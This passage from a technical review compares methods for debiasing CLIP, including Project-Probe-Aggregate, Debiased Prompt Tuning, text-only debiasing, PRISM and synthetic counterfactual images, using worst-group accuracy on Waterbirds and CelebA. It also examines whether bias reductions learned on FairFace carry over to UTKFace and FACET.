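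### Guessing groups from a model's mistakes

A model that relies on the background makes most of its mistakes on images with misleading backgrounds, so its mistakes can stand in for group labels. The simplest method based on this idea, *Just Train Twice* (2021), trains an ordinary model briefly, collects the training images it gets wrong, and trains a second model on data that repeats those images many times.

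With a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, rather than CLIP, the collected errors included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. But these birds made up only 19.1% of the errors, and about half of the errors were waterbirds on water, which are a common group. Removing the waterbirds on water lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, probably because waterbirds of any kind are only 23% of the training images and benefit from extra weight. Swapping each collected image for another from the same group made almost no difference (86.0%). The mix of groups among the repeated images apparently matters more than which images they are.

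*Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* applies the idea to CLIP. The method first trains only the last layer of the image encoder in the ordinary way and collects the misclassified images into a "calibration set". It then retrains that layer to move each misclassified image's embedding towards the average for its class, estimated from correctly classified images, and away from the embeddings of random images of other classes. A second loss does something similar for the whole training set, because the calibration set may be too small on its own. Without this second loss, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 76.9% to 69.7% with ResNet-50.

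With a vision transformer, the method reached 88.2% on the worst Waterbirds group and 84.8% on the worst CelebA group, compared with 90.8% and 88.3% for the best methods with true training labels. With ResNet-50 on CelebA, the gap was over 10 points (73.7% against 84.1%). *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* also groups the method with those that use validation labels in its comparison.

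### Project-Probe-Aggregate

The linear classifier of Zhu and colleagues, which matched or beat the contrastive adapter in the earlier comparison, comes from a method named Project-Probe-Aggregate. It tries to get better guesses by making the first model more biased:

1. **Project.** Embed one sentence per class, and remove from every image embedding the part that lies along these sentence embeddings. If the rows of Z are the sentence embeddings, this means multiplying by Π = I − Zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹Z. Then train a linear classifier to predict the class from what is left. With much of the information about the bird gone, the classifier relies more on the background.
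2. **Probe.** Split each class into images that this classifier gets right and images that it gets wrong. For two classes, this gives four guessed groups. Train a second linear classifier on the full embeddings to predict the guessed group. During training, add τ ln β to the score of each group, where β is the group's share of the data and τ is about 1.
3. **Aggregate.** Add up the weight vectors of the groups in each class. The result is an ordinary classifier with one weight vector per class.

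The term added in the second step lowers a rare group's scores more than a common group's during training. A group with 1% of the images gets ln 0.01, or −4.6, and a group with 70% gets −0.4. To recognise the rare group despite this, the classifier has to learn higher scores for it. The term is left out at prediction time, so the higher scores then offset the group's rarity.

Zhu and colleagues state that the final classifier has the best possible average accuracy when every group counts equally, but their proof has a gap, so the case for the method rests on its experimental results. The optimal rule sums exp(s) over the groups in a class, where s is a group's corrected score, whereas the method sums s itself. If the scores are 3 and −3 for the groups in one class and 1 and 1 for those in another, the optimal rule chooses the first class (20.1 against 5.4) and the method chooses the second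 (0 against 2).

Those results are good. With CLIP ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, the guesses found 80.4% of the waterbirds on land, and 44.3% of the guessed minority images belonged to that group. *Just Train Twice* found almost as many with the same encoder (78.6%), but only 24.1% of its guesses belonged. The next table shows worst-group accuracy in percent for versions of Zhu and colleagues' method:

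| Version | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed groups, no projection | 81.6 | 70.0 |
| Guessed groups, with projection | 84.3 | 91.1 |
| True training groups | 86.8 | 91.5 |

The projection adds 21 points on CelebA but less than 3 on Waterbirds. With the projection, results using guessed group labels are within 2.5 points of those using true labels on both datasets.

The method still depends on validation labels. Zhu and colleagues checked worst-group validation accuracy after each of 100 passes through the data and tried five values of τ. Fixing τ at 1, the value they recommend on theoretical grounds, lowered the Waterbirds result only to 82.7% and left CelebA unchanged, so the labels seem to matter little for choosing τ. They had no validation set for BAR, a collection of pictures of six actions in typical and unusual places, so they used the last model. With ResNet-50, it scored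 76.8% on the worst group, compared with 74.4% for zero-shot CLIP and 54.9% for an ordinary linear classifier.

The projection also requires CLIP's text embeddings to capture what the class names mean. Zhu and colleagues warn that it may fail on tasks such as diagnosing illness from X-rays.

### Asking the model to name the attribute

If the team knows which attribute is misleading, it can prompt the model to classify that attribute directly. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*, found that CLIP is much better at this than at the target task. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 59.4% for bird type and 90.6% for background. Adding an instruction to ignore the background raised worst-group accuracy on bird type by only 2 points.

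They explain this contrast with a simplified model of CLIP's training. In this model, each image has a noisy feature that shows the class and a clean feature that shows the attribute, and the two usually agree. Captions that mention "waterbird" or "water" are therefore paired with nearly the same images, so the text encoder learns nearly the same embedding for both words. The image encoder gives more weight to the clean feature. As a result, classifying images by bird gives roughly the same answer as classifying them by background.

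Prompting for Robustness, a method from Setlur and colleagues, uses CLIP's guesses about the attribute to divide the training images into groups. It then trains a linear classifier with Group DRO, a procedure that lowers the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. Setlur and colleagues prove that the worst-group error is at most the error that would remain if the true groups were known plus the error rate of CLIP's guesses. This bound is reassuring when the guesses are nearly perfect, but it is of little use when a quarter of them are wrong.

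*Debiased Prompt Tuning* combines such guesses with CoOp, the prompt-tuning method described earlier:

1. Write one sentence for each value of the attribute, such as "a photo of a bird in a forest" and "a photo of a bird on water". Assign each image the value whose sentence is most similar.
2. Combine this guess with the known class to get the image's group.
3. Give each image in group g a weight proportional to (1/N) · exp[η(1 − p)]. N is the size of the group, p is the average probability that the current model gives to the correct class in that group, and η sets how much extra weight difficult groups receive.
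4. Rescale the weights so that every class has the same total.
5. Train the prompt on the weighted loss. Recompute the weights with each batch, and move the old weights 30% of the way to the new ones to keep training stable.

Suppose a class has one group of 1,000 images with p = 0.9 and another of 50 images with p = 0.5. With η = 5, an image in the small group gets 148 times the weight of one in the large group, a factor of 20 for group size multiplied by 7.4 for difficulty. The small group then has 88% of the class's total weight. As the model improves on the small group, p rises and this share falls.

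With ViT-L/14, the guesses about the background were right for 72.0% of the images in the worst Waterbirds group. This is well below the figure from Setlur and colleagues, which may be because the sentences were different. The guesses about gender in CelebA were right for 97.1% of the images in the worst group. Guesses based on an ordinary model's mistakes were right for only about 16% of the worst group in each dataset.

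The next table compares guessed and true groups within each method, again by worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Method and encoder | Waterbirds, guessed | Waterbirds, true | CelebA, guessed | CelebA, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 84.3 | 86.8 | 91.1 | 91.5 |
| *Debiased Prompt Tuning*, ViT-L/14 | 86.5 | 87.1 | 88.4 | 88.3 |
| Setlur and colleagues, ViT-L | 91.1 | 93.2 | 88.1 | 90.8 |

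Using true groups adds at most 2.7 points. The second row is the most relevant for someone with no group labels, because *Debiased Prompt Tuning* used guessed groups for the validation images too. When it replaced them with groups inferred from an ordinary model's mistakes, accuracy dropped to 63.2% on Waterbirds and 55.6% on CelebA.

Comparisons with a different method that uses true labels are harder to interpret because reported results for that method vary between papers. For Group DRO on Waterbirds with CLIP ResNet-50, Zhu and colleagues report 75.1% and *Debiased Prompt Tuning* reports 83.7%. A method can therefore seem to beat "full supervision" in one paper but not in another.

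Naming the attribute works only if someone has thought of it and the model can recognise it. Setlur and colleagues used GPT-4V, a more general model, to find chest drains in 2,400 X-rays, because a drain can indicate a collapsed lung. Their method raised worst-group accuracy from 51.8% to 68.6%. But GPT-4V also assigned the test groups, so its mistakes affect the reported accuracy as well as the training.

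### What wrong guesses do

Suppose a class has 50 minority images and 1,000 majority images. A method that guesses group labels finds 80% of the minority images (40) but also labels 5% of the majority images (50) as minority. Only 40 of the 90 images in the guessed minority group belong there, because even a 5% error rate adds many wrong images when the majority is so much larger.

Such guesses are still useful for training. If the guessed minority and the remaining 960 images each get half of the total weight, the true minority images get 23% of it, compared with 5% without reweighting and 50% with perfect labels. The 10 missed images get no extra weight, but if the guesses were based on the biased model's mistakes, that model already classified those images correctly.

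The same guesses do more harm when used for testing. Suppose a model is right on 60% of the true minority and 95% of the majority. Its accuracy on the guessed group, which contains 40 minority images and 50 majority images, is (40 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.95)/90, or 79%. The model would look 19 points better on the minority than it is. The size of this error depends on how hard the wrongly added images are, which can't be known without labelling some of them. Zhu and colleagues found that their method tolerated random errors in up to about 10% of the guesses, but real errors tend to cluster in particular kinds of image.

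### Choosing settings with few labels

Choosing settings by average accuracy can undo the debiasing. With settings chosen by worst-group validation accuracy, *Just Train Twice* reached 86.7% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group and 81.1% on the worst CelebA group. With settings chosen by average accuracy, it reached 62.5% and 40.6%. Two other methods that train without group labels lost between 14 and 53 points from the same change.

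Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* that validation images usually contain the same misleading correlation as the training images, so a biased model scores well on them. They add that a model's accuracy on common cases can fall for a time while it learns the rare ones, so a rule that stops training when average accuracy drops may stop too early.

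These experiments trained whole networks, not adapters or prompts on a frozen CLIP. But the CelebA results given earlier for CLIP ResNet-50 suggest the same conclusion, since choosing by average accuracy would select the linear probe over the contrastive adapter, which is far more accurate on the worst group.

A small labelled validation set can prevent such a choice. *Just Train Twice* repeated its selection with smaller validation sets and measured worst-group test accuracy:

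| Part of the validation set used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| One fifth | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| One tenth | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| One twentieth | 76.0% | 82.2% |

One tenth of the Waterbirds set is 119 images, perhaps 13 of them waterbirds on land. One twentieth of the CelebA set is 993 images, with about 8 blond men. This can be enough to choose a setting because the choice is often between a good one and a very bad one. It is too few images to tell two good settings apart, and the drop in the last row for Waterbirds shows that selection can also fail.

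About 50 validation images from the smallest group seem a sensible minimum. At 85% accuracy, they give a standard error of 5 points, compared with 10 points for 13 images. If the group makes up 1% of the data, finding 50 means labelling about 5,000 random images. It is much quicker to check by hand only the images that a method guesses are in the group. At the 44% precision of Project-Probe-Aggregate, this takes about 113 images. The sample leaves out group members that the guesses missed, so it is better suited to choosing settings than to the final test, which needs separate images and preferably more of them.

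A team with no group-labelled validation images can use guessed groups for validation too. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) reports that inferred groups work for model selection if they differ enough in their mix of images. The team could also select by accuracy on the worst class, which requires only class labels. *Change is Hard* (2023) found that this lowered worst-group accuracy by 2.4% on average compared with selection by true groups, and that it was the best criterion without group labels on 10 of 12 datasets. Worst-class accuracy is a weak signal on data like CelebA, though, because blond men are under 6% of the blond people in the training set. In validation data with the same mix, a model could misclassify all of them and lose less than 6 points of accuracy on the blond class.

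## Training on balanced data written by a language model

The Waterbirds training set has only 56 pictures of waterbirds on land, but a language model can write thousands of captions describing such scenes. Each caption's group label is known because the request specifies the bird and the background. Several methods use these captions to debias CLIP, either in place of training images or together with unlabelled ones. They rely on a caption having nearly the same effect in training as the picture it describes, which is only partly true.

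### Why a sentence can stand in for a picture

CLIP's training makes a photograph more similar to its own caption than to other captions, but images and captions still occupy separate regions of the embedding space. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found this in *Mind the Gap* by embedding 5,000 captioned photographs. They define the gap as the average image embedding minus the average text embedding. In CLIP, where every embedding has length 1, the gap has a length of 0.82.

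Text can still replace images because the gap is similar for all pairs. Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language*, averaged the gap within each class of a photo collection and found almost the same length (0.88 ± 0.04) and direction every time. The gap was also nearly perpendicular to the differences between embeddings. If x is an image embedding, y the embedding of its caption and g the gap, then x ≈ y + g. For two class sentences t₁ and t₂,

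x·t₁ − x·t₂ ≈ (y·t₁ − y·t₂) + g·(t₁ − t₂)

The last term is close to zero when g is perpendicular to the difference between the sentences. A prompt that classifies the caption correctly should therefore also classify the photograph correctly.

The approximation is rougher for single pairs, where the average cosine similarity between one pair's gap and the overall gap was only 0.70. Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on image embeddings to recognise 80 kinds of object, then tested it on caption embeddings. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed objects and false alarms, fell from 67.9% on images to 54.3% on captions. Closing the gap by subtracting the average image embedding from the images and the average caption embedding from the captions raised the score on captions to 61.7%. Some of the remaining loss probably has a different cause, since captions don't always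 mention every object in the picture.

The cause of the gap is disputed. Liang and colleagues attribute it to both initialization and training. An untrained network gives similar outputs for all inputs, so two untrained encoders start with two separate clusters. When the researchers removed the gap before training a small CLIP model, training reopened it to 0.75. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes the gap to the contrastive loss in a high-dimensional space, and *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) cites experiments in which initialization was not the cause.

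Closing the gap does not in itself remove bias. Liang and colleagues found that widening it to 0.97 slightly reduced how often CLIP gave FairFace portraits a crime-related or animal label. For white people, for example, the rate fell from 15.7% to 13.7%. Making the gap too small increased the crime-related errors. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) reports that closing the gap after training did not improve the model's performance.

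Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues also used text to repair a biased classifier. They trained it on Waterbirds images, then continued training on sentences about the groups it got wrong. Accuracy rose from 32.3% to 55.6% for waterbirds on land and from 65.2% to 82.7% for landbirds on water. A classifier trained only on sentences reached about the same accuracy for waterbirds on land (56.4%).

### Text-Only Debiasing

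Yang and colleagues combined this idea with prompt tuning in a method named Text-Only Debiasing. For Waterbirds, it works as follows:

1. Ask GPT-4o for 100 very short captions of waterbirds that describe only the bird's appearance, and repeat the request ten times. Do the same for landbirds, land scenes and water scenes, which gives 1,000 descriptions of each.
2. Join a random bird description to a random scene description. Make equal numbers for the four groups, 10,000 captions in all.
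3. Write one prompt per group, consisting of trainable vectors followed by the names of the bird type and the background. All four prompts share the same vectors.
4. Embed the captions and the prompts with the frozen text encoder. Adjust the vectors so that each caption is most similar to the prompt for its own group.
5. To classify a photograph, use its image embedding in place of the caption's. Find the most similar of the four prompts and report only its bird type.

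A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities, and training lowers a ranking loss:

L = Σ max(0, γ − P_true + P_other)

The sum runs over the three wrong groups, and γ is the required margin. If γ is 0.5 and the probabilities are 0.6 for the right group and 0.3, 0.07 and 0.03 for the wrong groups, only the first wrong group contributes, and the loss is 0.2.

Predicting the background as well as the bird is meant to prevent overfitting specific to text. The captions contain the class names, so a prompt can succeed by matching the word "waterbird" in the caption to the same word in the prompt, which is impossible with a photograph. When Yang and colleagues trained prompts to predict only the class, the loss on captions fell while the loss on test images rose. When they trained prompts to predict the background too, the two losses followed each other more closely. Word matching is still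 possible because the captions also name the background, but the prompt now has to distinguish the bird from the background.

The CelebA captions are less varied than one would expect from their number, because they combine phrases from a small set. There are only two phrases for hair colour, two for gender and between 4 and 53 for most other features. Each caption contains one phrase for hair colour, one for gender and three for other features, in random order.

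### Which results to trust

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for the full method and for versions without one or both of its parts:

| Version | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 45.3 | 39.6 | 72.8 | 75.9 |
| Joint prediction, no training | 47.2 | 44.4 | 78.4 | 82.6 |
| Text training, class only | 71.5 | 71.5 | 80.0 | 85.0 |
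| Text training, joint prediction | 87.8 | 84.0 | 85.3 | 86.4 |

On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, joint prediction raises the reported worst-group accuracy by 16 points, from 71.5% to 87.8%, but the 71.5% is doubtful. The paper lists the same worst-group accuracy, average (81.9%) and gap (10.4 points) for ResNet-50, and two such different encoders are very unlikely to have the same values for all three. At least one of the entries is probably a copying error. The CelebA figures don't have this problem, and there joint prediction adds 5.3 points with ViT-L/14 and 1.4 with ResNet-50. The second gain is smaller than the standard error for a group of 180 blond men.

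Other entries are also repeated. The projection method of Chuang and colleagues has the same worst-group accuracy (61.4%) and average accuracy (86.4%) on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14 as on CelebA with ResNet-50. Unmodified CLIP has a worst-group accuracy of 61.9% on CelebA whether the misleading attribute is being chubby or wearing a hat. It is better to leave out comparisons that depend on these entries.

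The full method's scores don't repeat in this way, and they are high for training without images. With ViT-L/14, its worst-group accuracy is close to that of Zhang and Ré's contrastive adapter on both Waterbirds (87.8% against 86.9%) and CelebA (85.3% against 84.6%). With ResNet-50, the two methods are level on Waterbirds, but the full method is 3.6 points behind on CelebA. Its clearest weakness is average accuracy on Waterbirds, which is 88.8% with ViT-L/14, compared with 96.2% for the adapter.

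Yang and colleagues also trained their prompts on Waterbirds images, with equal numbers from each group. One image per group helped a little. With 53 per group, which they count as the whole of the smallest group, worst-group accuracy was 1.3 points lower than with text, a difference of about one standard error. Training on 10,000 captions therefore worked about as well as training on 212 balanced images. This is useful when images of a group are hard to find, but it doesn't show that text is better than images, because other methods can use all 4,795 training images by giving more weight to those from rare groups.

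### What text-only training still depends on

**Naming the bias.** Someone has to tell GPT-4o which classes and which misleading attribute to describe. Yang and colleagues tested a wrong choice on CelebA with ResNet-50, where gender is the misleading attribute:

| Attribute predicted along with hair colour | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (unmodified CLIP) | 75.9% |
| Heavy makeup | 80.7% |
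| Chubby | 83.9% |
| Age | 84.4% |
| Big nose | 85.0% |
| Gender | 86.7% |

Balancing the captions on the wrong attributes still gave much of the gain, possibly because the extra phrases in the captions come from a list that includes gender, so the captions could have balanced gender anyway. CelebA is also an easy case, because unmodified CLIP already does fairly well on it. The same test on Waterbirds, with captions that never mention the background, would be more informative.

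**Labelled images for choosing settings.** In the main experiments, Yang and colleagues used group-labelled validation images to decide when to stop training and which settings to use, so the method is image-free only in training. The learning rates differ by dataset and encoder, and one is 0.000103, which suggests a fairly fine search. In the test above, however, they chose the settings by average accuracy, which requires class labels but not group labels. With gender as the second attribute, worst-group accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 86.4% when they used group labels. Group labels were apparently unnecessary in this test, though it again covered only CelebA.

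Each task needs its own text and its own prompt, because captions about birds don't help with hair colour. Adding attributes to a task is easier than adding a new task. A prompt trained for gender, age and wavy hair together had a worst-group accuracy of 84.4% to 85.8% for each attribute, compared with 75.9% to 78.7% for unmodified CLIP. However, the number of prompts doubles with each yes/no attribute, so this task needs 16.

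Randomly pairing GPT-4o's descriptions of birds and backgrounds breaks the link between the two, even if GPT-4o associates them. It cannot remove a link inside a single description, such as a waterbird with "wet feathers", or add visual details that the text leaves out. Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues point out that texture and object orientation are hard to put into words. In one of their tests, on simple coloured shapes, they used text to predict that a classifier would recognise 50% of pink triangles, but it recognised 99%.

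### PRISM: letting the language model name the bias

In *PRISM*, Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues (2025) have the language model find the misleading attributes itself. They first give it the class names and ask for attributes that might bias CLIP. They then ask for scene descriptions in which the class and the attribute can be swapped, so that every class appears with every attribute. The second request includes an example about pandas, camels, bamboo and deserts, which points the model towards backgrounds. This is a considerable hint for Waterbirds, where the background is the misleading attribute.

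The method then learns a matrix P that multiplies both text and image embeddings. For two descriptions with projected similarity s, the loss is

- 1 − s, if they share a class but differ in the attribute
- max(0, s − m), if they share the attribute but differ in class

The procedure averages each kind of loss over its pairs and adds the two averages. A margin m of 0.6 worked best. Suppose "a waterbird on a lake" and "a waterbird in a forest" have a similarity of 0.8, while "a waterbird in a forest" and "a landbird in a forest" have one of 0.9. The first pair contributes 0.2 (1 − 0.8) and the second 0.3 (0.9 − 0.6), so training pulls the two waterbird descriptions together and pushes the two forest descriptions apart. Contrastive adapting does much the same with images, but it has to infer which images share an attribute.

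PRISM-mini is a version of PRISM that needs no training. It needs only a list of attributes from the language model, which it embeds, and then it removes everything that lies along these embeddings. It uses the same formula that Project-Probe-Aggregate uses to remove the class sentences.

Unlike Text-Only Debiasing, both versions change the image embeddings, where much of CLIP's gender bias seems to lie. But *Freeze and Reveal* found that text was the main source of bias in PaliGemma2, another image-text model. Debiasing its text encoder alone left a gender gap of only 0.01.

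The next table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with average accuracy in parentheses:

| Version | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 36.4 (89.3) | 38.3 (92.8) | 72.8 (87.6) | 75.8 (82.4) |
| PRISM-mini | 69.5 (92.6) | 62.0 (91.7) | 82.6 (84.4) | 70.3 (79.2) |
| PRISM | 84.2 (93.6) | 70.2 (91.9) | 84.0 (86.9) | 83.3 (89.0) |

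PRISM's worst-group accuracy is lower than that of Text-Only Debiasing in all four cases, by 1 to 4 points in three of them and by 14 on Waterbirds with ResNet-50. PRISM's average accuracy on Waterbirds is 5 to 7 points higher, though the two papers start from different baselines. PRISM-mini is less reliable, and on CelebA with ResNet-50 its worst-group and average accuracy were both lower than those of unmodified CLIP.

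Molahasani and colleagues also repeated the CelebA experiment with five language models, which tests how much the method depends on the text:

| Language model | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 58.9% | 90.1% |
| DeepSeek r1 (8B) | 68.3% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT o1 | 77.9% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 86.9% |

The choice of language model changed the result by 25 points, and with two of the five models, worst-group accuracy fell below unmodified CLIP's 72.8%. Capability explains at most part of this difference, since o1 did worse than GPT-4o mini, although Molahasani and colleagues conclude that more capable models give better results. Some of the variation may be due to chance differences between sets of descriptions. They averaged three runs with different random starting values, but this doesn't show how much the result would change with a second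 set of descriptions from the same model. A team using this method should generate several sets and test each one on labelled images.

They also checked whether CLIP shows the same bias on text as on images, by classifying generated descriptions of birds in various places. The table shows the accuracy for each group, where the two "unusual" groups pair a bird with the wrong kind of background:

| Group | Images | Descriptions |
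|---|---|---|
| First usual pairing | 99.0% | 100% |
| Second usual pairing | 59.8% | 96.8% |
| First unusual pairing | 87.6% | 33.1% |
| Second unusual pairing | 38.3% | 41.9% |

Molahasani and colleagues take this as confirmation that the biases are similar. Both columns show a strong effect of the background, but the worst group for text is one that CLIP handles well in images. Much of a correction learned from text could therefore go to the wrong group. Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues found much closer agreement on Waterbirds, where the accuracy predicted from text for waterbirds on land was 32.6% and the actual accuracy was 32.3%. However, their classifier was trained on Waterbirds images, so this result provides little evidence about zero-shot CLIP.

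### A list of biased words with unlabelled photographs

*Target Bias Is All You Need* (Jang, Jung and Wang, 2025) uses a list of words, called a bias corpus, that describes only the attribute to remove, together with ordinary unlabeled photographs. The method does not need the class names, so in principle one trained module can serve many tasks.

For gender, GPT-3.5 wrote 72 words, such as "uncle" and "bride", and 20 openings, such as "portrait of", which combine into up to 1,440 phrases. Jang and colleagues used about 26,000 photographs of people from UTKFace, FACET and a third collection. For backgrounds, they used about 150,000 pictures of animals and other objects.

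Small adapters split each image embedding into a bias part and a neutral part, and only the neutral part goes on to other tasks. The loss combines several terms. A heavily weighted reconstruction term keeps the two parts together from losing what was in the original embedding. Another term uses centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two sets of embeddings by their patterns of similarity. If K and L are the tables of similarities within each set, after centring, then

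CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

where ⟨K, L⟩ multiplies the tables entry by entry and adds up the products. CKA is 1 when the same items are close together in both sets, even if the embeddings themselves look quite different. Comparing patterns in this way suits text and images, which lie in separate regions. The aim is to gather whatever relates the photographs to the gendered phrases in the bias part. In one test, raising the weight of this term from 0.1 to 10 increased worst-group accuracy from 70.2% to 78.5%.

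The *Supplementary Material of "Target Bias Is All You Need"* reports much weaker results on Waterbirds. With ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy rose from 45.5% to 66.6%, while average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 84.6%. With ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy rose from 32.1% to 50.0%, but average accuracy fell from 92.3% to 72.5%. In the same comparison, the formula of Chuang and colleagues reached 69.8% on the worst group with ResNet-50. Independence from the task thus seems to reduce accuracy substantially on Waterbirds.

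GPT-3.5's published list of gendered words includes "host", "actor" and "master", although the prompt excluded nouns that fit either gender. The age list repeats several words and contains "cradle", "ancestor" and "descendant", which don't describe anyone's age. Such lists are short enough for a person to check in a few minutes, unlike 10,000 generated captions.

### Synthetic photographs in place of text

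Generated images avoid the gap between text and images altogether. Abdel Magid, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *They’re All Doctors*, made about 100,000 synthetic pictures of people at work, in which the person changes and the scene stays the same:

1. A language model, Llama 70B, writes about 8,300 captions for some 270 professions, such as "A chef garnishing a dish in a professional kitchen setup." A filter removes words about gender or race.
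2. An image generator makes three pictures for each caption. The request specifies traits such as age, gender and skin colour, because generators fall back on stereotypes when a request leaves them open.
3. A segmentation model marks the visible parts of the body, such as the face, hair and arms.
4. A second generator fills the marked parts with four different people for each picture.

Abdel Magid and colleagues call these versions counterfactuals. They train with CLIP's usual image-text loss plus a second loss of the same form that compares images with each other. The second loss is low when two counterfactuals made from the same picture are closer to each other than to the other pictures in the batch, so it trains the model to ignore who is in the scene. Unlike adapter training, this changes CLIP's own weights. Afterwards, they average the new weights with the original ones to limit the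 damage to other abilities.

With equal parts of old and new weights, gender MaxSkew on FairFace fell from 0.26 to 0.13 with ViT-B/16. In a balanced collection, this means the overrepresented gender's share of the results fell from about 65% to 57%. Race MaxSkew fell from 0.41 to 0.25, and MaxSkew for combinations of race and gender fell from 0.66 to 0.41. ImageNet accuracy dropped from 68% to 61%, a large drop for a method that its developers describe as keeping similar performance on other tasks.

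The training pictures seem to reduce bias more than the extra loss does. On a second set of photographs, race MaxSkew was 0.41 after training with CLIP's usual loss alone and 0.39 with both losses in equal parts. Increasing the number of profession pictures from 25,000 to 100,000 lowered gender MaxSkew on FairFace from 0.17 to 0.13, so even the smaller set gave most of the improvement.

Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that both the language model and the image generators have their own biases. The generators sometimes fail to produce the requested traits, so balanced requests can result in unbalanced pictures. The procedure also leaves clothes and posture unchanged, and these can reveal gender. If the original picture shows a nurse in a dress, the nurse will wear it in all four versions.

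## Testing whether the debiasing carries over to a new dataset

Most of the bias reductions reported so far were measured on images much like the training images. A team that debiases CLIP with FairFace portraits will usually want to search other pictures, so it needs to know whether the reduction transfers. In published tests, some corrections worked about as well on a second collection of cropped faces as on the first, but the gains nearly vanished on photographs that show the whole body.

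### A ratio for measuring transfer

The basic test has four steps:

1. Measure the unmodified model on test images from the training dataset and from a new dataset.
2. Train the adapter or prompt on the first dataset, and choose its settings without looking at the second.
3. Freeze the trained part and repeat both measurements with the same queries.
4. Compute the relative reduction on each dataset, and divide the second by the first:

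R = 1 − (bias after / bias before)

transfer ratio = R_new / R_training

A ratio of 1 means the whole reduction in bias carried over, 0 means none of it did, and a negative ratio means the correction reduced bias on the training dataset but increased it on the new one.

Relative reductions are easier to compare than raw MaxSkew values, which depend on how much of the collection a search returns. In the earlier portrait example, men's average similarity to "a smart person" was half a standard deviation above women's. If the search returns the top tenth of the collection, 71% of the results are men and MaxSkew is 0.35. If it returns the top half, 60% are men and MaxSkew is 0.18. Halving the difference between the averages lowers the first score by 44% and the second by 47%, so the relative reduction hardly depends on the share returned. This matters because Zhang and colleagues always looked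 at the top 1,000 results, about a tenth of their FairFace test set but about half of their UTKFace test set.

The transfer ratio is unreliable when the model starts with very little bias on either dataset. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, CLIP-clip, which deletes embedding entries, lowered gender MaxSkew from 0.066 to 0.059 on its training dataset and from 0.185 to 0.097 on a new one. The ratio is 4.5 only because the first reduction was so small.

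### The prompt of Berg and colleagues

Berg and colleagues trained a gender-debiasing prompt on each of two face datasets and tested it on both. The table shows the change relative to unmodified CLIP:

| Trained on | Measure | FairFace | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | MaxSkew | −69% | −37% |
| FairFace | NDKL | −73% | +17% |
| UTKFace | MaxSkew | −8% | −35% |
| UTKFace | NDKL | +4% | −3% |

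For MaxSkew, the transfer ratio is 0.54 from FairFace to UTKFace and 0.24 in the other direction.

The first ratio is weak evidence because unmodified CLIP had almost no bias to remove on UTKFace, where its MaxSkew was 0.034. NDKL also rose very little in absolute terms, from 0.014 to about 0.016. Berg and colleagues suggest that the two measures disagree because facial expressions vary less in UTKFace, but the disagreement could also be due to chance.

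The result for transfer from UTKFace to FairFace is firmer, because unmodified CLIP has a clear gender bias on FairFace. The prompt trained on UTKFace lowered the larger gender's share of the results from about 63% to 62%, while the prompt trained on FairFace lowered it to 54%. This may be because the FairFace training set is about four times larger, as Berg and colleagues point out. Another possible reason is that CLIP's scores on UTKFace show so little gender bias that the adversary had little to learn from. The UTKFace evaluation also includes the training images, so even the 35% reduction on that dataset does not show how well the prompt would work on new UTKFace faces.

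All these figures are for the prompt trained with the adversarial loss alone. Berg and colleagues did not report a transfer test for the version that adds the image-text loss.

They also tested whether debiasing for one attribute carries over to another. On FairFace, the prompt trained with gender labels reduced race MaxSkew by 40%, from 0.549 to 0.332, and race NDKL by 45%. The most over-represented race thus fell from about 25% of the results to 20%. The transfer ratio for MaxSkew is 0.58.

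This is encouraging for teams that have gender labels but no race labels. However, the prompt may have reduced racial bias only by making CLIP less sensitive to the wording of queries. It also considerably lowered CLIP's accuracy on ordinary images, and a search that responds less to the word "smart" may also respond less to whatever CLIP associates with that word. Testing the version with the image-text loss would help to show whether the debiasing itself carried over or the queries just had less effect. Training a prompt on race labels would show how much of the racial bias this approach can remove.

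### The joint method on three datasets

The module of Zhang and colleagues, which subtracts an estimated bias vector from both images and text, had a more thorough test. They trained it on FairFace and measured it on FairFace, UTKFace and FACET. These are the changes in gender MaxSkew:

| Encoder | FairFace | UTKFace | FACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | −63% | −65% | −7% |
| ViT-B/32 | −35% | −24% | −4% |
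| ViT-L/14 | −43% | +5% | −2% |
| ViT-H/14 | −28% | −21% | −4% |

With ViT-B/16, transfer from FairFace to UTKFace was complete, with a ratio of 1.03. Transfer also worked in reverse, as a module trained on UTKFace reduced gender MaxSkew by 58% on UTKFace and by 54% on FairFace. UTKFace is therefore large enough to train a correction that works on FairFace, so its size is probably not the main reason that the prompt of Berg and colleagues failed in this direction.

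But the choice of encoder matters a lot. With ViT-L/14, the 43% reduction on FairFace did not carry over to UTKFace, where the score rose from 0.066 to 0.069, an increase too small to mean anything. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much results varied between training runs, so we can't tell whether ViT-L/14 is a harder case or this run was unlucky.

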